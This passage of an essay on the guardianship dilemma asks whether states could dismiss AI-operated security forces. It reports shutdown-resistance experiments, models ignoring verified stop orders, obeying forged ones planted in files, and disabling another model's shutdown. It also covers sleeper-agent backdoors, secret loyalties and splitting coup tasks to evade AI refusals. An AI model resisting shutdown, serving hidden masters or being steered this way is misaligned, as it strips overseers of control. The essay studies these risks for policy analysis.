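In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein examined 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, Huawei alone at least 50, and American companies 32. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (Hillman and McCalpin, 2019) identified 73 agreements in 52 countries for Huawei's urban surveillance and policing systems. Both studies mapped sales rather than how hard the systems would be to give up, so they show how many governments could become dependent on them but not how many have.

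Feldstein notes that Chinese sellers often offer cheap loans with the equipment. A government that removed the cameras would usually still owe the money and would also have to pay for replacements. Phone networks in the United States, though different from surveillance systems, give a rough idea of the cost. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small phone companies remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and two years later the regulator estimated that the work would cost about $5 billion. Cameras, cables and control rooms are also expensive to replace, and poorer governments would struggle to pay that much.

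*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. Governments like these seldom have courts that could order them to stop using it, and a ruler who bought face recognition during protests may fear that switching it off would endanger him.

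### Why governments could stop

Courts were decisive in stopping Robodebt and SyRI, and an outside panel put pressure on LASER. The people affected also had some way to contest the systems. Robodebt's victims, for example, received letters stating a sum they could challenge. People usually never learn that their data has passed through a German police platform, which helps explain why campaign groups brought those complaints.

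A court ruling did not always keep a system switched off. The German judges objected to how the laws were written, so legislators could write new ones. Robodebt was harder to revive because no new law could make a yearly average evidence of what someone earned in a particular month.

The agencies also still had people who could do the work, such as Dutch inspectors and Los Angeles patrol officers. Australia's welfare agency could return to checking evidence partly because it accepted fewer cases.

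Most importantly, these agencies faced no armed enemy that could attack once their systems were off. A welfare office that stops looking for overpayments for a year loses some public money, but it can recover many of the overpayments later. Still, rising murders were enough to bring back face recognition in New Orleans, so a threat much smaller than war can reverse a withdrawal.

Military functions usually lack the first and third of these conditions. Courts rarely review targeting decisions, many of which are secret, and people abroad can seldom sue. In 2010 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a lawsuit by Anwar al-Awlaki's father to stop the government from killing his son in Yemen, partly because the judge thought courts could not decide such a question. The judges in the Anthropic cases ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of a company and did not consider whether AI targeting had harmed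 anyone.

In wartime an enemy is ready to attack, and an army cannot later recover what a missile destroys. Armies can keep trained staff if they pay for them, so whether they meet the second condition depends on their own choices. Military payroll and routine maintenance are exceptions, since they resemble civil administration more than air defence. Counter-terrorism policing is closer to the military cases, and Reul justified keeping data analysis as a way to prevent serious crime.

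The value of a system to its users may matter as much as any of these conditions. Robodebt produced wrong debts, SyRI reportedly found no new fraud, and the Los Angeles police could not measure PredPol's effect on crime. The police in New Orleans and Germany wanted to keep their tools, and largely did. There are too few cases to separate this explanation from the others. But if usefulness does explain the difference, Maven's users would probably resist giving it up even if a court ordered them to, because they resemble the German investigators far more than the Los Angeles officers.

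## Guards who are strong enough to refuse dismissal

Officials who like a system can delay its removal, but they rarely threaten the government that wants it gone, as armed guards can. In most delegated work the principal keeps the means of dismissing the agent, but in security the agent may hold them. An employer can call the police if a sacked bookkeeper refuses to leave, but a government that dismisses its army has nobody stronger to call if the army stays.

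### The guardianship dilemma

In what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, a ruler with dangerous enemies needs a guard strong enough to defeat them, but a guard that strong can also defeat the ruler, or at least resist removal. It may do so if it would gain from taking power or keeping its post. A ruler who foresees this must either pay the guard enough to make loyalty the better choice, or keep it too weak to revolt and accept worse protection.

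Each step has exceptions. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) acknowledge in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that submarines can defend a country without being much use in a coup. Some guards want neither power nor a permanent post. Rulers can also share power instead of paying or weakening their guards. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because their leaders share power with the commanders they fought beside, and their long history together makes both sides' promises believable.

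Still, guards turn on rulers often enough to justify the worry. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader.

### The price of loyalty

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) studies a government that knows a strong army may later stage a coup. A stronger army costs more to keep loyal. Suppose a coup has a 40% chance of bringing the soldiers £10 billion and otherwise brings them nothing. They will stay loyal only if loyalty is worth at least £4 billion to them. If a larger army would have a 60% chance of success, keeping it loyal costs at least £6 billion, and the government must also pay for the extra weapons.

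Soldiers must also believe that the money will keep coming. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the model, a ruler cannot credibly promise high enough pay when groups in society are fighting hard over public spending, so the ruler's best response is to keep the army smaller than the country needs. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model cannot explain why real coups happen, because no coup ever happens in it.

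*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that can allow democracy, pay soldiers well to prevent it, or use soldiers but underpay them and risk a coup. Under some conditions, risking a coup is the elite's best choice.

The model is most relevant to dismissal after a country becomes democratic. The new government inherits a large army that it will want to shrink. The soldiers know this, so they do not believe promises about their future pay. The government can only offer them money now, which may be worth less to them than a military dictatorship, so the prospect of dismissal can provoke a coup. A foreign enemy makes the government's promises more believable because the government will continue to need the army.

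Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and remained democratic, with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies built to repress the poor took power. But Costa Rica had had only one coup in the previous six decades, so its army may have been easy to abolish because it was already weak. McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that the government's promises to pay the army would be worthless. Disbanding an army takes time, and as long as the army could stage a coup, the government has good reason to keep paying it.

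### How an outside enemy affects loyalty

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual argument overlooks that a general who overthrows the ruler still has to face the country's enemies. A dangerous enemy therefore gives him a reason to stay loyal.

In their model, an army of strength s beats an opponent of strength x with probability s/(s + x). The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and the outside enemy has strength T. The general's position under the ruler is worth b, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country himself. Attempting a coup costs him c. His choices are worth:

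Loyalty: b × s/(s + T)

Coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

A loyal general keeps his position only if he beats the enemy. A disloyal one has to beat both the ruler and the enemy.

The paper's graphs use b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. With these values, a general whose army has strength 4 stays loyal when the enemy also has strength 4, because loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10. He revolts if the enemy's strength is 1, because loyalty is then worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34.

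If the ruler knows the enemy is weak, she can prevent the coup by cutting the army's strength to just under 2.2, where the general has no reason to revolt. This lowers the army's chance of beating the enemy from 80% to 69%.

The ruler is worse off if only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If she keeps the army at 2.2 and the enemy turns out to be strong, the army's chance of winning is 35% instead of 50%. If she raises it to 4 and the enemy turns out to be weak, the general revolts, and his coup has an 80% chance of success. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from uncertainty about threats, not the threats themselves.

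Other researchers have found that coups are rarer during wars and crises. This fits the model, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as soldiers at the front having fewer opportunities to plot. Researchers also cannot easily measure how far rulers and generals disagree about a threat. The model assumes that the enemy will fight whoever governs, but a general who can make peace with the enemy has less reason to be loyal.

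### A guard without wages or a career

An AI-operated system draws no salary and does not fear prison. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would rather rule than serve, which need not be true of software. If a system has no stake in its own future, it will not revolt to protect its position, and the ruler does not have to pay for its loyalty. But if its goals turn out to conflict with the ruler's, she cannot control it with pay or punishment.

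The premise about strength still holds, because drones that can defeat an invader can also defeat the police, no matter who directs them. The people around the system also still have wages and careers to protect. The supplier wants its contract renewed and the officers want to keep their commands, so promises about the future matter as much to them as they did to the soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

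AI could make rulers more uncertain about threats. Generals already know more about threats than rulers do because watching enemies is part of their job. A government that gets its intelligence from the same system that defends it, as Maven's planned machine-generated reports might allow, may have no independent estimate of the threat. A supplier that wants larger orders could overstate the threat, and the ruler would then buy a stronger guard than she needs. In the model, an ambitious commander revolts under those conditions.

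### Guards who took over

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli warned that an able mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness at his employer's expense, while a poor one will lose the war. Milan hired Francesco Sforza in 1447 to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians, allied with them against Milan, and became its duke in 1450. The alliance made it safer for him to turn on Milan, but Venice made peace with Milan in 1449 and was at war with Sforza again by 1452.

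The captain Carmagnola won Venice a great deal of territory. According to Machiavelli, the Venetians came to think he had lost his enthusiasm for the war, but feared they would lose the territory if they dismissed him. They executed him in 1432.

Machiavelli was a biased judge of mercenaries. He had organised a citizen militia for Florence, which broke and ran at Prato in 1512. He also discounted the loyal captain John Hawkwood, arguing that Hawkwood never won a victory big enough to test his loyalty. If only disloyal captains count as evidence, the examples cannot show how often mercenaries turned on their employers.

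The British East India Company gained control of Indian states without a coup, through subsidiary alliances in which a ruler paid for Company troops on his territory and gave up other military ties. The nizam of Hyderabad, whom the Marathas had defeated in 1795, agreed in 1798 to pay for six battalions. He also had to dissolve a corps of more than 10,000 men under French officers, which Company troops surrounded and disarmed that October. In 1800 he gave the Company land in place of the yearly payment. The Company then collected the revenue from that land itself, so he could no longer put pressure on his guards by withholding their money.

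The ruler of Awadh, in northern India, signed a similar treaty in 1801. He reduced his own army and gave up about half his territory to pay for Company troops, which left him with less money to build another army. When the Company annexed Awadh in 1856, claiming misgovernment, its last ruler offered no armed resistance.

The East India Company had defeated Awadh in 1764 and forced the 1801 treaty on its ruler, so the case is better evidence of how a strong power absorbs a weak one than of what happens to a state that hires its guards freely. Hyderabad also depended on the Company, but it kept its ruler until India took over the state in 1948.

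Wagner, a Russian private army, mutinied when the government tried to end its independence. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, but Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He called off the march that day after Belarus brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

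Wagner mutinied even though, according to President Vladimir Putin, the state had spent 86 billion roubles on its fighters in the year to May 2023. The mutiny's timing fits the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues that soldiers may revolt when they expect the government to cut them back. It fits less well with the idea that war keeps armies loyal. However, the day before the mutiny, Prigozhin publicly denied that Ukraine had been about to attack Russia. If he believed this, he saw a smaller threat than the Kremlin claimed, and McMahon and Slantchev would expect that to make him less loyal. He also said that he wanted to remove the defence leadership and not Putin, so he may simply have been trying to keep his job.

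### Guards who left

Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by standing aside while somebody else overthrows the ruler. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the old one. An AI supplier may be in a similar position if it expects the next government to renew its contract.

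A guard can also leave a state defenceless without being disloyal. In 1995 the military government of Sierra Leone hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, to fight rebels who were approaching the capital. With a few hundred men, the company helped drive them back and recover the main diamond fields. A peace agreement in November 1996 required the company to leave, and it did around the end of January 1997. On 25 May soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, and invited the rebels to join their government.

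The company's departure does not fully explain the coup, because the soldiers had other grievances, including cuts to their rice rations and Kabbah's reliance on a rival militia. But Kabbah had lost a force that could have protected him and had nothing comparable to replace it. The Afghan government was in a similar position after its helicopter mechanics went home.

To test for these dangers, a government has to ask whether its other forces could remove a guard that tried to seize power and, separately, who would take over the work immediately if it dismissed the guard. Sierra Leone could end its contract but had no good replacement ready. By 1856 Awadh had no good way to remove its guard or to replace it.

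### Would the AI system itself refuse?

When a state tries to dismiss an AI-operated system, the system, its supplier or the people who command it could resist. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the original definition by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015). Under this definition, a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

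In theory, staying on is useful for almost any goal, because a system cannot finish its task once somebody turns it off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the technical literature predicts resistance to shutdown in any system that pursues goals strongly enough. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the argument more precise in 2024. He considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and does not care about tampering as such, it will prevent anyone from pressing the button.

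Thorstad replies that such an agent might also have goals that favour shutdown, such as respect for what people want, and that its preferences may depend on what someone asks of it. For example, his dog would rather eat the unpleasant things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to.

Experiments have found that some AI models resist shutdown, but how often they do so depends heavily on their instructions. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned the models that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only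 to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

These results may reflect confusion about priorities more than a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same kind of test and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the prompt stated that shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the test involved a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer.

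Researchers also disagree about how much sabotage depends on prompts that stress the importance of the goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation without such language, which businesses seldom use. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz said that their prompts did not stress the goal, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together.

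Even if emphatic language explains much of the resistance, AI guards might still resist dismissal. Armies routinely tell guards that the mission matters more than anything else and that they must not leave their posts. A developer who wrote such orders into an AI system's instructions could recreate the conditions that produced resistance in the laboratory.

### Stop orders, real and forged

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of AI systems working on programming tasks. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, or 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

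Most models nearly always stopped when told to. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate on any set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time on every set. At a rate of 0.3%, an army that ordered 10,000 such systems to stop would expect about 30 to carry on.

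Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request. Some models cited unfinished work or doubts about the request, but many gave no reason. The failure rate for the developer sessions is probably somewhat too high, because in 18.5% of the answers used to calculate it, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

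When the researchers removed the signature check, most models more often failed to stop. On the set of tasks where resistance was highest, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23.0%. The researchers also hid unauthorised stop requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

A border system that stops whenever it receives an order to stop would be easy for a government to dismiss, but a smuggler could dismiss it too. A system that ignores suspicious messages may also ignore orders from its own government. A signature can distinguish real orders from forged ones, but it also gives control of the system to whoever controls the signing key.

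Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models stop when asked, so a model that persuaded its operator never to ask would have passed. The tests covered only software work and did not examine goals that a model might have acquired in training. Nobody has shown that these rates apply to an air-defence system.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, is also cautious. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. None of the studies was realistic enough to support firm conclusions about systems in use. Striking results attract more attention, so the sample probably favours studies that found a danger. But the studies may also understate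 the danger, because the models were already a generation old and researchers cannot responsibly stage the most dangerous situations.

Developers can try to design systems that are less likely to resist, but Thorstad argues that the proposed designs greatly reduce performance. A government that chose one would be making the old bargain of accepting a weaker guard in exchange for a more obedient one. Obedience alone would not make the guard easy to dismiss. *The Law of Stop* notes that one such design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the system moves to a safe state.

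### Suppliers and commanders

A supplier can usually withdraw its service more easily than it can force a customer to keep it. Whoever limited the satellite links of Ukraine's drones could do so without warning, but Anthropic had no soldiers to keep Claude running at the Pentagon. The East India Company was much more dangerous because it commanded troops inside its customers' territory and collected the taxes that paid for them. A modern supplier would come closer to that position if its staff operated a country's weapons and the country had dismissed its own soldiers.

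People inside the state who command the system could resist more directly. Prigozhin had to persuade thousands of men to march on Moscow, and any of them could have refused. A commander with an AI-operated force might need only the signing key and a few technicians, although he would still face any forces that stayed loyal to the government.

Corrigibility offers no protection against a commander who refuses dismissal, because a corrigible system obeys whoever it recognises as its operator. Suppose a parliament votes to dismiss a general who holds the only key to the country's drones, and he orders them to keep flying. If the parliament orders the drones to stop, they will work as designed and keep flying, because the order lacks the general's signature.

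## Security forces without local loyalties

If the general in that example commanded soldiers instead of drones, some might refuse to act against a parliament their own families had elected. Local loyalty means an agent's ties of family, faith, region or class to the people its principal orders it to act against. These ties make soldiers unreliable for a ruler who wants to use force at home, so rulers have looked for soldiers without them for more than a thousand years.

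Outsiders can also be fairer than locals. Medieval Italian cities often hired their chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city, because a local man would have favoured his own family's faction. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent paratroopers based in another state, who escorted the students to class. Soldiers from elsewhere are less influenced by a town's majority, whether it is right or wrong.

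### The caliphs' Turkish guard

The Abbasid caliphs ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq. Al-Mu'tasim, caliph from 833 to 842, built up a guard of Turks from Central Asia, many of whom he had bought as slaves. Historians disagree about how many were slaves and how much that mattered to him. The Turks had no relatives in Baghdad and no part in its quarrels. When they clashed with the city's residents, al-Mu'tasim moved the capital up the Tigris to Samarra, which separated them further from the population.

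Soldiers bought as slaves could be very loyal to their master. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* quotes a chronicle's story about a commander in the civil war of 811–819 whose army had fled. He urged his slaves and freedmen to save themselves, but they refused to leave him and attacked the enemy. The chronicler may have embellished the story, but Muslim rulers kept using slave soldiers for almost a thousand years, so many of them must have thought the practice worked.

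In December 861, Turkish officers killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in his own palace. He had been trying to reduce the Turks' power, so they had reason to fear for their positions. The historian al-Tabari, who was alive at the time, records the murder in *Incipient Decline*. Al-Mutawakkil's successor died within months, possibly of poison. Al-Tabari's *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* covers the next few years, when the officers installed caliphs and then turned on them. They deposed one in 869 after he failed to pay their troops, and killed the next in 870.

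Al-Mu'tasim had chosen the Turks because they had no stake in local politics, but within a generation many of them had acquired one. Wasif, who had worked as a slave armourer in Baghdad, became one of the men who controlled the court, and his son inherited his position. Another commander's son became the most powerful general in the caliphate. The caliphs had no steady supply of new recruits to set against these families.

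Later rulers bought slave soldiers despite such examples. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI*, slave soldiers murdered a ruler of the Samanid dynasty, which governed eastern Iran and part of Central Asia, in 914. Yet the Buyids, who conquered western Iran and Iraq a few decades later with infantry from their own people, soon recruited Turkish slave cavalry. They often seem to have favoured the Turks because they thought them more loyal, which caused disputes in the army over pay and privileges. Either group could turn on a Buyid ruler, but his kinsmen had better claims to his throne than a slave did.

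Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought a regiment of slave soldiers, known as mamluks. They were loyal to him, but in 1250 they killed his son and heir, Turanshah, who was promoting his own followers over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. They recruited mainly by buying boys from abroad, and their own sons usually could not join the military elite. This limited inherited power, but men who had trained in the same household stayed loyal to one another and fought rival households for the throne.

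Slave armies don't seem to have made rulers safer. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. The paper attributes the difference to how rulers raised their armies. European kings got their soldiers from landowners, who could demand limits on royal power in return. Sultans with imported slave armies had less need to bargain with local notables, so the notables never became strong enough to restrain them.

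The explanation is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* compares later data and finds that between 1000 and 1800 the average reign was 15 to 18 years in both China and Europe, while in the Islamic world it fell from about 16 years to 11. China did not raise its armies from feudal landowners in those centuries, so long reigns were possible without European feudalism. The comparison also draws on Blaydes and Chaney's data, so it does not independently confirm their result. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) found that European monarchs lasted longer when the crown passed to the eldest son, perhaps because ambitious nobles could wait for a known heir. Rules of succession may therefore explain part of the gap.

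### When soldiers refuse

Rulers worried about local loyalty because soldiers sometimes refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready. Some militiamen had already failed to report for duty. The acting head of the local party, Helmut Hackenberg, asked Berlin for instructions, got no answer in time and told his forces to hold back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Nobody in Leipzig disobeyed a clear order to shoot, so the case is better evidence of how doubts about obedience affect officials than of whether the troops would have fired.

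Soviet hardliners seized power on 19 August 1991 and sent tanks into Moscow. Some tank crews went over to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where he was. The coup collapsed on 21 August. The officers feared a massacre and doubted that their orders were legal, but they may also have doubted that the coup would succeed.

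In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal to obey did not stop the army. The Chinese government declared martial law on 20 May, and crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city centre. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into the capital and later went to prison for five years, but his army went in under other officers. On the night of 3–4 June, soldiers from several parts of China opened fire and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

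Soldiers without local ties do not always obey either. In April 1930, two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles, Hindus from the Himalayan foothills in the service of British India, refused to fire on mostly Muslim protesters in Peshawar, outside their home region. In Bahrain, by contrast, the Sunni monarchy, which rules a Shia majority, had recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other Sunni countries, and its forces held together against mass protests in 2011, with Saudi and Emirati reinforcements. Human soldiers can refuse out of conscience or political sympathy, so replacing local troops with foreign ones reduces the risk of refusal but does not remove it.

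In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure how much such refusals matter by comparing 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Larger campaigns were more likely to make soldiers and police defect, and campaigns that did were much more likely to win.

Critics have questioned the sample and the categories. A protest that police crush on its first day may never enter the data, which would make protest look more successful than it is. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) pointed out that many movements that researchers count as nonviolent included riots and petrol bombs. Soldiers may also defect because they see that the government is about to fall, which makes it hard to tell whether defection causes the fall. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that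 fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the previous decade. Defection is a real check on governments, but it was already failing more often before any government had replaced its soldiers with machines.

### From refusal to disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats soldiers' refusal to obey orders as one example of why institutions serve people. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want because people deliberately steer them and because institutions need human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and workers spend much of that money as consumers. Likewise, a state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials cannot mistreat them without limit.

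If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also be more effective than people were at pursuing the harmful goals that institutions already reward. Losses in one area then spread to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that supports jobless citizens gains power over them. Eventually people might be unable to influence events or even to secure food and land. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe, which could happen without an AI rebellion or a human plot.

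According to the paper, security forces restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers may overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or abandon it when somebody else revolts. They can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they grow. States may automate anyway, because they compete with other states and because AI systems, if kept under control, don't take bribes or build their own power bases.

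*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, deals with deliberate seizures of power by one person or a small group. One of the three risk factors it identifies is that institutions replace their staff with AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict.

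An AI system could also be built with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its declared principal. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company would be best placed to create one. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then design its successor the same way, so by the time an army bought a system and its inspectors began testing it, the original tampering might be several generations old.

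The last factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Its owners could take over the army's robots or secretly build a force of their own. The three factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with the best hacking tools could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. AI could also help with older methods of taking power, such as propaganda and the selective prosecution of opponents.

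Both works support an argument with four premises:

1. A ruler needs many people to cooperate before he can use force at home.
2. AI-operated forces could remove that need.
3. Once they do, nobody is left to refuse, and the check disappears.
4. People who have lost the check have no means of restoring it.

### How many people a ruler needs

A ruler rarely needs everyone's cooperation. Suppose 30 of his 100 army units would fire on civilians. If clearing one square takes 10 units, he can do it even though most of his army would refuse, but he cannot hold down an uprising in every city if that takes 60. The Chinese government in June 1989 was closer to the first case. It could replace a general who refused and call in units from elsewhere.

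Now suppose that AI-operated forces can do the work of 40 of those 60 units. The ruler needs only 20 human units and has 30 willing ones, so he can suppress the whole country. Soldiers who refuse can no longer stop him, even though a third of the work still depends on soldiers. A government that waits for full automation before worrying about this would therefore act too late. Forethought similarly notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

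No state has forces like these yet. Forethought's scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The drones over Ukraine still depend on operators, mechanics and factory workers, who could refuse orders as soldiers can. But a few hundred technicians are easier to select, watch and pay than 100,000 soldiers, so automation could make refusal a weaker check long before it replaces everyone involved.

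Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that gets most of its revenue from oil. Oil-rich governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers, which may make them less responsive to other citizens. The evidence for this effect is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state depends less on its citizens. But oil states still needed human soldiers, so their history doesn't show what happens when a state can use force without them.

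### Machines that refuse

An AI-operated force has no family in the crowd. Its loyalties are whatever dispositions its makers and operators have given it, deliberately or by mistake. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (2026) compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers the company's general models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

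Automation could strengthen the check that soldiers provide when they refuse abusive orders, if machines refused more reliably. General Xu risked prison by refusing, and most of his colleagues did not take that risk. An AI system has no career to lose, and if its training worked, every unit would refuse the same order.

But a commander may be able to deceive such a system more easily than he could deceive a soldier. A militiaman in Leipzig could see that the marchers were unarmed and might recognise a neighbour among them. An AI system might have only its sensor data and its commander's reports. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to help with a coup. They could also divide the work into steps that each look harmless. One system might map a square, another close the bridges for repairs and a third reschedule the guards, so that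 none receives an order it ought to refuse. Forethought therefore recommends that developers also keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions.

### Finding a secret loyalty

A system that reliably refused in tests could still have a hidden master. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the basic technique in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. The trigger was simple, though, and it would be much harder to build a system that recognised its master in many situations and planned on his behalf.

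Some evidence also suggests that auditors can find hidden objectives. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model such an objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An army that rents a system from a company and may only question it would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

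For this reason, Forethought wants developers to give independent auditors access to a model's internals, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. It also recommends that armies use AI from several independent companies to develop their systems, so that no single company could corrupt them all. Both measures depend on the auditors being nearly as capable as the company they audit. If one company's AI is far ahead, as in the exclusive-access scenario, nobody else may be able to check its work.

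### Should AI soldiers follow the law?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Under their proposal, the agents would refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, such as an order to kill a political opponent. Earlier proposals would have required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read laws and reason about them.

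The events in Moscow in 1991 and Beijing in 1989 show where such a rule might help. In Moscow, the plotters held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home while claiming that he was too ill to govern and that his vice president had lawfully taken over. A law-following system would have refused to storm the parliament if it had known he was being held, but it might have obeyed if it had only the plotters' announcement. In Beijing, the government itself had declared martial law. A system trained on Chinese law might have accepted the declaration and entered the city, though it could still have refused to shoot unarmed people.

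A law-following force would therefore offer more protection against an illegal coup than against a cruel government that acts legally. A ruler who controls parliament can also change the law first. Forethought supports the rule but raises similar difficulties. Laws are often ambiguous, different authorities may disagree during a constitutional crisis, and the AI may lack the information to judge. Some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be crimes, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. A very cautious system would also refuse many proper orders, and an army that found the system useless in a war would remove the rule.

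### Who holds the veto

The Pentagon did not want Anthropic to hold a veto over military operations, and the same objection applies to any refusal a developer builds into an AI system. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company could describe its commercial or political preferences as safety rules.

The lack of a mandate cannot be the whole objection, because nobody elected the Alpha officers who stayed out of the Russian parliament either. But those officers decided for one unit, and others could have decided differently, whereas a company's rule would apply to every system it had supplied. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, legislators would write the rules and companies would only implement them. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, since somebody still has to decide in training how the model should interpret an unclear law, and that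 is likely to be the company's engineers.

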